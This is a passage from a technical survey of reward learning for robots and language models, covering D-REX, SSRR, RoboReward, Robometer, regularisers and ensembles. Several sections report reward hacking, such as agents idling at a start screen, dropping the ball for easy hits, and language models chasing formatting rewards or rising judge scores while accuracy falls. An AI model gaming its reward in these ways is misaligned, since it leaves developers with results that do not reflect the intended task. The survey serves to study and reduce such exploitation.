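The evidence on where the answers should come from is more direct for separate reward models. In *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards* (2025), a small "student" language model learns from a larger "teacher" with the help of a reward model. The student improved by 1.44% when the reward model was trained on the teacher's answers, and by 2.65% when it was trained on the student's own. The paper attributes the difference to coverage, since a reward model trained on the teacher's answers has to judge answers from a student that writes differently.

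*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes a comparison of two sources of preference data. For every base model tested, training on both sources gave a higher average score than training on either one. Different subjects benefited from different sources. Shum and colleagues similarly found that runs from two software agents made a better training set than runs from one. Both studies measured how well the reward model judges fixed answers, which the previous section showed does not reliably predict the quality of the policies it will train.

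Pan and colleagues tried a similar mixture for DPO. Replacing 10% of the data with responses from the model itself raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen answers were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. Going to 20% brought no further gain. With the good answers, however, the score on a truthfulness test fell from 58.6 to 56.7.

The distillation experiment also varied the ratio of teacher to student answers. The ratio had little effect on how well the reward model told good answers from bad ones, but a significant effect on whether it could recognise the best among the good ones. A policy that already answers well needs this finer distinction to improve, but a test set of easy contrasts would not measure it.

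## What can be done when the dataset holds few failures?

Robot datasets usually contain few failures because people collect them to train policies by imitation, so they filter out the failed attempts. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, add that bad robot behaviour is slow and risky to produce. A language model can write thousands of bad answers in parallel, and a reader can judge them immediately. But a robot policy outputs motor commands, and nobody can tell how bad those are until a robot carries them out in real time, at some risk to its surroundings.

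A reward model trained only on successes can fit its labels by giving every attempt the top score. To add failures to the dataset, developers degrade a policy on purpose, edit recordings of successes, or keep the failed attempts they would normally throw away.

### Adding noise to a copied policy

D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), the 2019 successor to T-REX by Brown and colleagues, ranks trajectories without a judge. It first trains a policy by behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's recorded action from the recorded state. It then runs the cloned policy many times, replacing a share ε of its actions with random ones and varying ε between runs. D-REX ranks trajectories with less noise above those with more, and fits a reward to this ranking with the T-REX loss.

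For simulated robots, Brown and colleagues used 20 noise levels from 0 to 0.95 and generated five trajectories at each. For Atari games, they used five levels from 0.02 to 1 and generated 20 trajectories at each. Both methods produced 100 ranked trajectories, starting from a thousand recorded steps for the robots and ten recorded games for Atari.

The ranking is valid if the clone is clearly better than random behaviour and its expected return falls as the noise increases. Brown and colleagues use a simplified calculation to argue that the return should fall. Suppose the clone picks the best action with probability β, and there are so many actions that a random one is almost never the best. With noise ε, the chance of the best action is then β(1 − ε). If β = 0.6, it falls from 60% without noise to 30% at ε = 0.5 and to zero at ε = 1. The calculation treats states as independent, which they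 aren't, but the average return did fall almost steadily in tests on two simulated robots and seven Atari games.

This holds only on average. A trajectory with 40% noise can beat one with 35% by luck, so for the simulated robots D-REX discards any pair of generated trajectories whose noise levels differ by less than 0.3. With levels 0.05 apart, this removes 85 of the 190 possible pairs of levels. Brown and colleagues report that the rule stabilises training. The discarded pairs would be informative if their labels were accurate, but they are the pairs most likely to be mislabelled.

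The assumption that a clone plays worse with more noise can fail at low noise levels. In Breakout, the player has to release a new ball after losing one. A clone without noise may never press the button and stay stuck, but one that sometimes acts at random will eventually release the ball. Ranking the two by noise would place the stuck clone higher. Brown and colleagues found that clones without noise often got stuck in Atari games, so they set the lowest noise level there to 0.02. They also added four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranked them last. Without these recordings, the learned reward function often gave a small reward for staying alive, and some policies collected it by remaining at the start screen.

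A demonstrator's habits could cause a less visible failure. If the demonstrator spills water at the same corner on every trip, the clone does too. Very noisy clones may drop the cup before they reach the corner, so the spill occurs mostly in the top-ranked trajectories. A network that takes the arm's position as input could then learn to reward the spill, since the ranking contains no example of the same trip without it.

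The table gives true returns from the D-REX experiments. In the last column, the policy simply received a reward of 1 at every step.

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 973 | – |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
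| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks, although the scores come from the best of three training runs. The constant reward also beat the best demonstration on Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, so D-REX's results on those three games are weak evidence that it learned a good reward model. Enduro and Seaquest provide better evidence, because a player can survive indefinitely in these games by doing nothing, and the constant reward led to scores of about zero.

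### Fitting a curve of performance against noise

D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but not their values. In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) prove that, for three trajectories, the loss is lowest when the middle trajectory's return is exactly halfway between the other two, whether the noise levels are 0%, 50% and 100% or 0%, 1% and 100%. The proof assumes that the three returns can be set independently. In practice, a network given almost the same states at 0% and 1% noise has to predict almost the same return for both, so the problem is probably less severe than the theorem suggests.

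Their method, SSRR, estimates how fast performance falls. In tests on five Atari games and five simulated robots, an S-shaped curve described the relation between noise and true return almost perfectly:

σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀

Here η is the noise level, c and y₀ set the height of the curve, x₀ sets where it is steepest, and k sets how steep it is. The curve explained 99.6% of the variation on average, compared with 81.2% under the assumption Chen and colleagues attribute to D-REX.

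A learner without the true reward can't fit this curve directly. SSRR therefore begins with AIRL, which trains a first reward model and a policy together by contrasting the demonstrations with the policy's behaviour. SSRR then adds different amounts of noise to that policy, scores the resulting trajectories with the first reward model, and fits the curve to those scores. It trains a second reward model by least squares so that the predicted return of each trajectory matches the curve's value at its noise level. The curve smooths out errors in individual scores, but if the first reward model scores trajectories consistently too high or too low over a range of noise levels, the curve will be wrong there too.

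Chen and colleagues also add noise during AIRL training to make the first reward model more reliable on bad behaviour. They call this variant Noisy-AIRL. The table shows the correlation between learned and true returns, averaged over five trials, for two sources of noisy trajectories.

| Task | Clone, ranking loss | Clone, curve | Noisy-AIRL, ranking loss | Noisy-AIRL, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
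| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.883 | 0.860 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | −0.023 | −0.050 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 0.621 | 0.649 | 0.199 | 0.970 |

On Hopper, both losses worked well with trajectories from Noisy-AIRL and neither worked with those from the cloned policy, so the source of the bad behaviour mattered far more than whether the loss used the curve. On Ant, using the curve made the larger difference, but only with trajectories from Noisy-AIRL.

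Policies trained on SSRR's reward achieved true returns of 2,853 on HalfCheetah, 3,298 on Hopper and 3,944 on Ant, compared with 1,619, 1,574 and 2,185 for D-REX. For both methods, Chen and colleagues trained the policy on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true one, which can't be done without access to the true reward.

They also taught a real robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis from five mediocre demonstrations. The ball came back 32% faster than in the demonstrations, measured over ten successful strokes. The policy succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 20% for one trained with AIRL alone.

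Adding noise is a crude way to produce bad behaviour. In *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) point out that the damage depends on whether a random action falls at a critical moment, and that noisy trajectories cover only some of the ways to do a task badly. They tested more systematic ways of degrading trajectories and found that the learned rewards correlated with the true reward at least as well as those learned from noisy trajectories.

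Demonstrators may also have different habits. In *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators*, Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025) fit a separate noise curve for each demonstrator, then split each learned reward into a part shared by all demonstrators and a part specific to one. A penalty keeps the specific parts small, so the shared part has to account for as much of the reward as possible. This could help separate one person's habit from the task, but a mistake that everyone makes would still end up in the shared reward.

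### Turning successes into failures

All these methods have to run a degraded policy, which is easy in a simulator but unattractive with a real arm and a full cup of water. To build RoboReward, a dataset and pair of models, Lee and colleagues instead created failures from existing videos.

Counterfactual relabelling turns a successful episode into a partial or complete failure by changing its instruction. A vision-language model describes the episode, and a language model proposes other instructions that the video fulfils only partly or not at all. For a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot, "place pepper in the shelf" would count as partial progress because the robot moved the pepper, while "clean the pot on the stove" would count as no success. Clipping instead cuts the video off early, midway or late, before the task is complete, and leaves the instruction unchanged. With both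 methods, a vision-language model finally checks the examples and discards any whose score doesn't fit the five-step scale.

The pipeline produced 54,135 examples. Lee and colleagues combined them with original successes and with episodes from RoboArena, a collection of real policy tests in which people scored both successes and failures. They trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 45,072 episodes and tested them on 2,831 others with human-checked labels. The two sets had no tasks in common.

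They also trained the smaller model without some of the edited examples. The figures are the average distance between predicted and correct scores on the 1-to-5 scale, so lower is better.

| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without clips | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without clips or changed instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| No reward training | 1.032 | 0.929 |

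Removing the clips raised the error on the whole benchmark by 0.23, and removing the changed instructions as well raised it by another 0.38. No run removed the changed instructions alone, so these figures don't fully separate the two effects. Without either kind of edit, the model did worse than the same vision-language model before any reward training. The original successes all had a score of 5, which probably trained the model to give scores that were too high.

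However, the edited failures made almost no difference on RoboArena, the part of the test with natural failures. RoboArena counts for only about a twentieth of the overall figure, and most of the rest comes from the same editing process as the training data. The experiment therefore shows that edited failures help a model recognise other edited failures on many robots. It provides little evidence that they help with natural ones, at least when the training data already include natural failures from the same type of robot.

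The larger model had the lowest benchmark error of the 22 models tested, at 0.665. Lee and colleagues then used it without further training to provide the reward for a real robot arm learning two new tasks. They measured success over 20 trials per task.

| Reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
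| Human judge | 75% | 90% |

These results are stronger evidence than the benchmark because the policy produced its own failures during training and the reward model still provided a useful signal. In simulation, Lee and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's held-out accuracy and the success of policies trained on it. This link is closer than one would expect from the results of Tien and colleagues, possibly because these policies started from competent demonstrations and so had less opportunity to find strange behaviour that the reward model overrates.

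### Using failures that nobody has scored

Robometer, the reward model by Liang and colleagues, can also learn from natural failures without a score. It starts from a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model and adds three outputs. The first estimates progress after each frame, the second whether the task is complete, and the third predicts which of two videos better fulfils the instruction. The training loss is the sum of the losses for the three outputs.

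An unlabelled failure has no progress target, so training uses it only in comparisons. The procedure pairs it with an expert video for the same instruction, and the model has to pick the expert video.

The comparison is a separate output, whereas T-REX calculates it from the predicted rewards. Unlabelled failures can therefore improve the progress estimates only by changing the layers that the outputs share.

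The pairs that Liang and colleagues make from mismatched tasks and reversed videos also supply progress targets. The target is zero for a video that doesn't match the instruction, and in a reversed video it falls as the robot undoes its work.

To measure the effect of each addition, they trained one set of models on simulated tasks and tested it on unseen simulated tasks. They trained another set on Robometer's full collection of over a million trajectories and tested it on real videos from new scenes. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The last column shows the correlation between predicted progress and time in successful videos.

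| Training | τ, simulation | τ, new scenes | Correlation with time, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| With comparisons, no failures | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| With comparisons and failures | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

Comparisons improved the ordering even when the data contained no failures. On the new scenes, they accounted for more of the gain than the failures did, but in simulation, adding failures helped more. The correlation with time hardly changed, so a test that uses only successful videos would show almost none of the improvement.

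Robometer also ordered the new videos better than RoboReward's 4B and 8B models, which reached 0.50 and 0.47. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's data, it reached 0.55, so both the training method and the larger collection seem to have helped. They used Robometer and the smaller RoboReward model to train a real arm. On a one-stage task, success rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, it rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and didn't improve with RoboReward.

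RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, even though its training included many mismatched instructions. These comparisons come from Robometer's developers, who chose the tasks and test videos, but they collected the videos in scenes that none of the models had seen in training.

### Manufactured and natural failures

Each way of obtaining failures covers different mistakes and could also teach the model a shortcut. The shortcuts in the last column are inferences from how each method works, and their effect may be small.

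| Source | What it covers | What it leaves out | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Loss of control, from slight to total | Smooth, purposeful mistakes | Penalising jerky motion |
| Changed instruction | Competent work on the wrong task | Clumsy or unsafe work on the right one | Recognising generated wording |
| Clipped video | Stopping too early | Accidents along the way | Penalising videos that end mid-movement |
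| Reversed video | Undoing earlier progress | Damage that can't be undone | Recognising reversed motion |
| Natural failures | Mistakes that real policies make | Rare accidents and untested robots | Recognising the robot or policy |

A clip cut from a video of a successful carry never shows a dropped cup. A reversed video of pouring shows water rising back into the cup, which is easy to recognise and never happens in a real failure. Generated instructions may differ in style from those people wrote, so a reward model could partly learn to tell the two apart. Lee and colleagues used a language model to correct the spelling and grammar of the original instructions, which may reduce the difference in style. A developer could test whether the reward model relies on style by having the same language model paraphrase correct instructions and checking whether the scores change.

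Tian and colleagues tested how well three other reward models evaluate natural failures. ReWiND trains on successes and artificially altered versions of them. GVL prompts a general vision-language model, here GPT-5, to score the frames. Robo-Dopamine trains a vision-language model on automatically constructed progress labels. They compared each model's ranking of RoboArena trajectories with human evaluators' scores.

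The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly on picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% on using tools. Guessing would get 50%. In one video, a robot spilled nuts beside the plate while pouring, and two of the three models kept raising the reward. In another, a robot lifted a lid as instructed but knocked it into a bowl it was supposed to avoid, and all three models gave high rewards. Clips and changed instructions include few mistakes of this kind. The drop in accuracy may have other causes too. The test counted every pair with different human scores, however small the difference, so tool-use pairs would be harder to order if most attempts failed in similar ways.

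Showing GVL examples of failures improved its judgements without retraining. Written descriptions of typical failures had little effect. Adding images from real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on the simplest tasks, and adding frame-by-frame rewards for those failures raised it by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so these results don't show whether failures on one task help with another.

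Tian and colleagues call on laboratories and companies to release data on the failures that already occur in testing and normal operation. Such data still have to cover enough robots and tasks. Lee and colleagues trained the model with an error of 1.450 on natural failures from a single robot platform and successes from many others.

Natural failures may be most useful to a model that has already learned from broader data. Liang and colleagues trained Robometer further on about 11,000 simulated and real trajectories from RoboFAC, a dataset of robot failures and corrections. Its τ on that dataset rose from 0.44 to 0.80. The vision-language model that Robometer is built on reached only 0.10 after the same training.

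## What do weight penalties, ensembles and other regularisers do?

A regulariser restricts how the reward model can fit its existing labels, or how far the policy can exploit the learned reward. It adds no information about bad behaviour, as new failures would. Each kind targets a different error, so a penalty that stops a network from memorising its labels may not reduce errors in states that no label covers.

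### Weight penalties

A network with large weights can give very different rewards to two similar inputs, so it can easily memorise individual training labels. An L2 penalty discourages this by adding λ·Σθ² to the loss, where θ are the network's weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Every training step then pulls each weight slightly towards zero, and a weight stays large only if enough comparisons keep pushing it away from zero.

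The best λ depends on the number of labels, which keeps growing if the method collects comparisons while the policy trains. Christiano and colleagues therefore hold out a fraction 1/e of the comparisons, about 37%, and automatically adjust λ to keep the loss on these between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) applies the same rule to nine games. Its λ starts at 0.0001, rises by 0.1% per training step while the held-out loss is more than 50% above the training loss, and falls at a similar rate while the difference is below 10%. The reward model trains for 6,250 steps between rounds of policy training, so λ can change about 500-fold in that time.

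The rule has a lower limit because two nearly equal losses suggest that the penalty is preventing the network from learning what the labels contain. The rule therefore controls how much the network memorises. It does not protect against a shortcut like the human hand, which predicts held-out labels as well as training labels.

Ties can also keep the rule from responding to memorisation. Ibarz and colleagues record a tie as half a preference for each clip, so even a perfect prediction of a tie has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Suppose 80% of the comparisons are ties and the network has memorised the rest of its training pairs, with a loss of 0.05 on each. Its average training loss is 0.56. If it has learned nothing general and predicts a tie for every held-out pair, its held-out loss is 0.69. That is only 1.23 times the training loss, so the rule leaves λ unchanged. Ties are common in games where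 points are rare, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

A poor fit to the labels can be harmless. In the racing game Enduro, the reward model's loss was more than four times the lowest possible value, because the simulated judge labelled the higher-scoring clip as better even when the scores differed by only one point. The model didn't learn these small differences, but it learned from important events such as crashes. Its rewards correlated strongly with the score, and the agent played better than the human demonstrator.

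### Penalties on the size of the rewards

Rankings leave open the scale of the rewards and, for segments of equal length, a constant per step. Ibarz and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the square of each predicted reward, which settles both. Take two one-step clips with rewards r₁ and r₂, where the first is better, and minimise

−log σ(r₁ − r₂) + 0.1·(r₁² + r₂²)

Without the second term, the gap between the rewards would grow for as long as training continued. With it, the rewards settle at about 0.8 and −0.8. Adding 5 to both rewards would leave the first term unchanged but greatly increase the second.

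Ibarz and colleagues later rescale the rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the penalty has no lasting effect on their overall scale. It can still affect their relative sizes. One reward of 10 adds as much to the penalty as a hundred rewards of 1, which discourages isolated spikes, though presumably only in the labelled clips used for training. Centring the rewards on zero is also arbitrary, which matters in tasks that can end early. Ibarz and colleagues avoid this problem by hiding the end of each game from the agent.

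*BaseReward* (2025), which trains reward models for text and images, tests a penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in a pair, (r_chosen + r_rejected)². This constrains only their midpoint, so it can't stop the gap between them from growing. Rewards of 50 and −50 have a penalty of zero, while rewards of 1 and 1 have a penalty of 4. The developers tried penalty weights from 0 to 0.1 and separately tested a correction for answer length. The length correction brought no improvement, and their default setup uses neither.

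### Allowing for wrong labels

Ibarz and colleagues also adopt the assumption of Christiano and colleagues that the judge answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability of a preference from P to

P′ = 0.9·P + 0.05

This weakens the gradient from labels that strongly contradict the model and also limits their loss. P′ can't fall below 0.05, so no single label can add more than −ln 0.05 = 3.0 to the loss. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss has no limit. If the model predicts that the losing clip is better by 10, the loss is 10, and at a difference of 100 it is 100.

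The limit changes which reward fits best. Suppose 100 people compare the same two clips and 99 prefer the first. The ordinary loss is lowest when the first clip's return is higher by ln 99, or about 4.6, so the one dissenting vote keeps the gap from growing further. With the 10% assumption, P′ can't exceed 0.95, which is below 99%, so the best fit makes the gap as large as the other regularisers allow, just as it would if the vote were unanimous.

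In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, human annotators mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the clips. Simulated mistakes at these rates had little effect on most games but seriously reduced performance on Montezuma's Revenge. Ibarz and colleagues kept the assumption in every test, so the results don't show how much it helped.

Regularisation can't correct mistakes that annotators make consistently. In Pong and Breakout, annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The learned reward then sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit.

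### A relearning test of the combined regularisers

Ibarz and colleagues used all three of these measures, along with random noise on the input images, dropout, and batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside the network on a common scale. They then ran a relearning test for each game, freezing the reward model from their most successful run and training a new agent on it for 50 million steps.

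The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside their reward models. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. The predicted reward rose sharply while the true score fell, because the agent had found loopholes in the learned reward. Ibarz and colleagues think the reward models were exploitable partly because they got the timing of rewards slightly wrong. Exploitation persisted only with frozen rewards. When labelling continued during training, annotators could mark the new behaviour as bad once it became common.

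Christiano and colleagues found something similar when they collected all their comparisons at the start. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

Neither experiment includes an unregularised version of the frozen reward for comparison, so the loopholes might have been worse without the regularisers. Still, combining several regularisers did not close the coverage gap.

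### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble is meant to reduce the effect of the arbitrary rewards that a single network gives to states outside its training data. Christiano and colleagues train three networks by default, each on its own sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement. They normalise each network's output before averaging, because a network with rewards between −50 and 50 would otherwise outweigh one with rewards between −1 and 1. Their test without an ensemble also changed how they chose the clips to label, so it can't isolate the effect of averaging.

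McKinney and colleagues studied that effect in a 20 × 20 grid. A wall with a two-cell gap divides the grid into two rooms, and the true reward, which ranges from −1 to 10, favours staying in the inner room. They trained the reward model on 2,500 simulated comparisons of 30-step segments. The sampler, the policy that trains alongside the reward model, mostly stayed in the inner room, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer one.

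They repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds. With a single reward network, some relearned policies did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With five networks, every relearned policy did at least as well as its sampler. The ensemble had hardly any effect on the samplers, so an evaluation of the samplers alone would have missed the improvement. The experimenters computed each relearned policy directly from the frozen reward, so a weak reinforcement learning algorithm can't explain the failures.

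McKinney and colleagues attribute the failures to cells in the outer room that received spuriously high rewards. If one of these rewards is higher than any in the inner room, the best policy under the model goes to that cell and stays there. Averaging the rewards from J networks reduces the variance of such errors from s² to s²/J if the networks' errors are independent.

The reduction matters because the policy goes wherever the predicted reward is highest, even if that is due to a large error in one cell. Suppose the outer room has 200 cells with a true reward of 0, and a single network's errors there follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4. The highest of the 200 errors is about 11 on average, which exceeds the inner room's best reward of 10. Averaging five independent networks cuts the standard deviation to 1.8 and the highest error to about 4.9, so the policy stays in the inner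 room.

The grid is an unusually favourable case for this argument. The network receives each cell as a separate input, so the weights for a cell that appears in no comparison keep their random starting values. Networks with different starting values will make largely unrelated errors there. An image-based network reuses the same visual features everywhere, so several such networks may misjudge a new scene in the same way. McKinney and colleagues themselves warn that what helps in small experiments may not help in larger ones.

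### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse what happens when the members' errors are correlated. If each error has variance s² and the average correlation between two members is ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

s²·[1/J + ((J − 1)/J)·ρ]

As J grows, the first term in the brackets approaches zero, but the second approaches ρ. The ensemble is therefore only as good as J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent networks. The table applies this formula to the 200 cells above, where an error greater than 10 leads the policy into the outer room.

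| Correlation ρ | Five networks equal how many independent ones? | Highest error, five networks | Highest error, 100 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 8.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 10.5 | 10.4 |

At a correlation of 0.9, even 100 networks don't keep the policy in the inner room. Reward models trained on the same labels can easily share errors. For instance, they can all learn to reward the human hand, whatever their starting weights.

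Looking for states where the networks disagree won't detect errors that all of them share. Disagreement reflects only the part of the error that differs between networks, which averaging already reduces. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every network overrates a certain kind of answer by 2 points, the scores are the same as if those answers really were 2 points better.

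Finding an error that the networks share therefore requires an outside measure of quality, such as human ratings. Noise in that measure shifts the apparent error of every network at once, so it looks like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside measures whose errors are independent. The experimenter calculates the networks' errors against each measure, then the covariance between the two sets of errors. The noise cancels out of this covariance on average.

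They also show how search amplifies the remaining error. If a system generates K answers and picks the one with the highest average score, the expected overstatement of its quality is at most √(2v·ln K), apart from a constant offset for the prompt. For normally distributed errors, v is the variance of the averaged error. Going from 10 to 1,000 answers multiplies this limit by 1.7, and the variance would have to fall to a third to offset that. If the networks' errors have a correlation of 0.5, going from five networks to infinitely many reduces the variance by only a sixth. The limit also applies to an adaptive search, provided the errors still satisfy the same assumptions given everything observed earlier in the search. A policy that has learned to exploit the reward model would probably violate that condition.

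Experiments with language models fit this analysis. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compares ensembles of reward models that were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members share a pretrained model and differ only in the random seed for fine-tuning. Both kinds are more robust than a single reward model, and the separately pretrained ensembles are particularly effective. Both still fail when all their members make similar errors.

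Pretraining each ensemble member separately takes a lot of compute, so developers also use ensembles whose members share most of one network. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison of two such designs, one that gives each member its own output layer and one that gives each member its own LoRA weights, which are small sets of trainable adjustments spread through the network. The LoRA version was harder to exploit, perhaps because its members can differ in more than the output layer.

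In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), language models judge another model's answers to school mathematics problems, and those judgements are its reward. Using several judges instead of one made the reward smoother during training. As with a single judge, however, the model's accuracy improved at first, then declined with longer training while the reward kept rising.

### Annotators who disagree

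People who label the same data may differ in care and patience. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, try to keep the resulting noise out of the reward by limiting how much the reward model can use about each state. An encoder network turns the state and action into a bell-shaped probability distribution over a set of internal variables, and a decoder network turns a random draw from that distribution into a reward. The training loss is

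preference loss + φ × (distance from a standard bell curve)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the encoder produced the standard curve for every input, the distance would be zero, but the reward would contain no information about the state. The encoder has to depart from the standard curve to convey any information, and each departure adds to the loss. Encoding a pattern that recurs across many annotators reduces the rest of the loss by more than it adds, which is usually not true of one annotator's mistakes.

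Xue and colleagues added this constraint to PEBBLE, a preference-based method, and simulated 100 annotators. The annotators differed in how random their choices were, how much they discounted earlier rewards, how often they gave the wrong answer (up to 20% of the time), and how readily they declared a tie. On a walking task, PEBBLE scored about 1,000 with a perfect annotator and roughly half that with the 100 simulated ones. Adding the constraint brought the score almost back to the perfect-annotator level.

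The constraint had to be surprisingly strong. On a running task, the return rose from about 200 at φ = 1 to 400 at φ = 10 and nearly 600 at φ = 100, and the trend was the same on all six tasks. Xue and colleagues point out that a strong constraint also narrows the range of the rewards. The narrower range alone shouldn't matter much, since the best policy doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. It seems more likely that returns improved because the reward model made clearer distinctions at φ = 100, giving high rewards only to really good behaviour.

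The method also uses an ensemble, but gives more weight to members whose distributions are further from the standard curve. The assumption is that a network which has learned nothing specific about a state will produce a distribution close to that curve. Two members at distances of 2 and 1, for example, get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. On the walking task, this weighting gave much steadier training than a plain average. A large distance doesn't guarantee a correct reward, though, and a network could produce a distribution far from the curve for an unfamiliar state by accident.

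All 100 annotators based their answers on the same true reward, so the experiments cover differences in reliability but not in what people want. The policies trained alongside their reward models, so the experiments did not test whether a new policy could learn from the frozen rewards.

### Regularisers for language-model rewards

Developers usually build a reward model for text by taking a pretrained language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score. Training on preferences also changes the hidden states, the model's internal representations of the text. These may lose general knowledge of language that would have helped the model score unfamiliar answers.

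*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) addresses this with a method called GRM. As *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes it, GRM keeps the word-prediction layer and trains it together with the scoring layer. The hidden states then have to remain useful for both. A related method, InfoRM, limits exploitation through mutual information, which Xue and colleagues' constraint also restricts.

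*reWordBench* (2025) targets a more specific error, in which a reward model changes its score when only the wording of an answer changes. Its regulariser penalises differences between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase. The resulting model lost less accuracy when the test inputs were altered, even in ways quite unlike paraphrasing, and a stronger penalty helped more. The exception was a set of questions about safety, a subject missing from the training data.

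The regularised model also did better under optimisation. A language model aligned with it produced consistently better outputs than one aligned with an ordinary reward model. However, another language model judged the outputs, so the comparison could miss faults that neither the judge nor the reward model detects.

### Restraining the policy

A regulariser can also act on the policy instead of the reward model. When developers train language models on a learned reward, they usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the policy's answers become less probable under the starting model. This keeps the policy close to text that the reward model can score accurately, but it also penalises real improvements that require a large change from the starting model.

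*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests an alternative that penalises large gradients of the training objective. This favours policies whose reward wouldn't change much if their weights changed slightly. In tests with models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, the method performed well with reward models of different accuracy. With the most accurate reward model, where exploitation was less common, it did slightly worse than reference resets, which periodically replace the starting model in the KL penalty with the current policy. On school mathematics problems, a small model trained without regularisation concentrated on the reward for correct formatting and gave fewer correct answers, which gradient regularisation prevented.

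For policies trained on recorded data, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, target a different kind of exploitation. Offline algorithms can join the first part of one trajectory to the last part of another, which is useful if the rewards are right. If some are too high, the joined route may look better than it is. Tu and colleagues illustrate this with six numbered places:

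| Route | Recorded? | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 3 → 5 | yes | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 → 4 → 6 | yes | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 → 4 → 5 | yes | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 2 → 4 → 6 | yes | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 → 4 → 5 | no | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The learned returns rank all four recorded routes correctly, so no comparison between those routes would reveal a problem. But an ordinary offline algorithm starting at place 1 will choose the unrecorded route through place 4, which is worth less than the route through place 3.

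Their method, DTR, uses a decision transformer, a network that learns to reproduce recorded actions given the return that followed them. Asked for a high return from place 1, it goes to place 3, because the best recorded route from there does. The policy's loss combines this imitation with the usual search for actions of high estimated value:

imitation loss − λ × (estimated value of the chosen actions)

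Here λ starts at zero and grows steadily during training. The policy first learns to follow the best recorded trajectories and only later gains more freedom to combine them.

Tu and colleagues tested DTR on nine datasets of simulated robots, using preferences from crowd workers. It scored 82.9 on average, compared with 77.4 for the best earlier method and 67.5 for a decision transformer alone. Using a constant λ lowered the score to 79.6, and leaving out reward normalisation, which rescales each ensemble member before averaging, lowered it to 80.3. On harder tasks with a simulated hand, DTR averaged 49.1 and the best alternative 41.3, though DTR scored lower than the decision transformer on both pen-handling datasets.

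This is more encouraging than the result of Tien and colleagues' penalty for leaving the data, perhaps because DTR imitates recorded actions directly instead of relying on a second learned network. But DTR needs good trajectories to imitate. Its scores may also be weak evidence of the reward model's quality, since Shin and colleagues found that a constant reward works nearly as well as the true one on some robot datasets. DTR did about as well with the learned reward as with the true one, which could mean that it tolerates errors in the reward or that performance on these datasets hardly depends on the reward.

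## What does dropout do in reward learning?

At each training step, dropout sets the outputs of randomly chosen units in a layer to zero. Each unit is dropped with the same probability p, called the dropout rate. The pattern of kept and dropped units is called a mask. Programs usually multiply the kept outputs by 1/(1 − p) so that the layer's average output stays the same.

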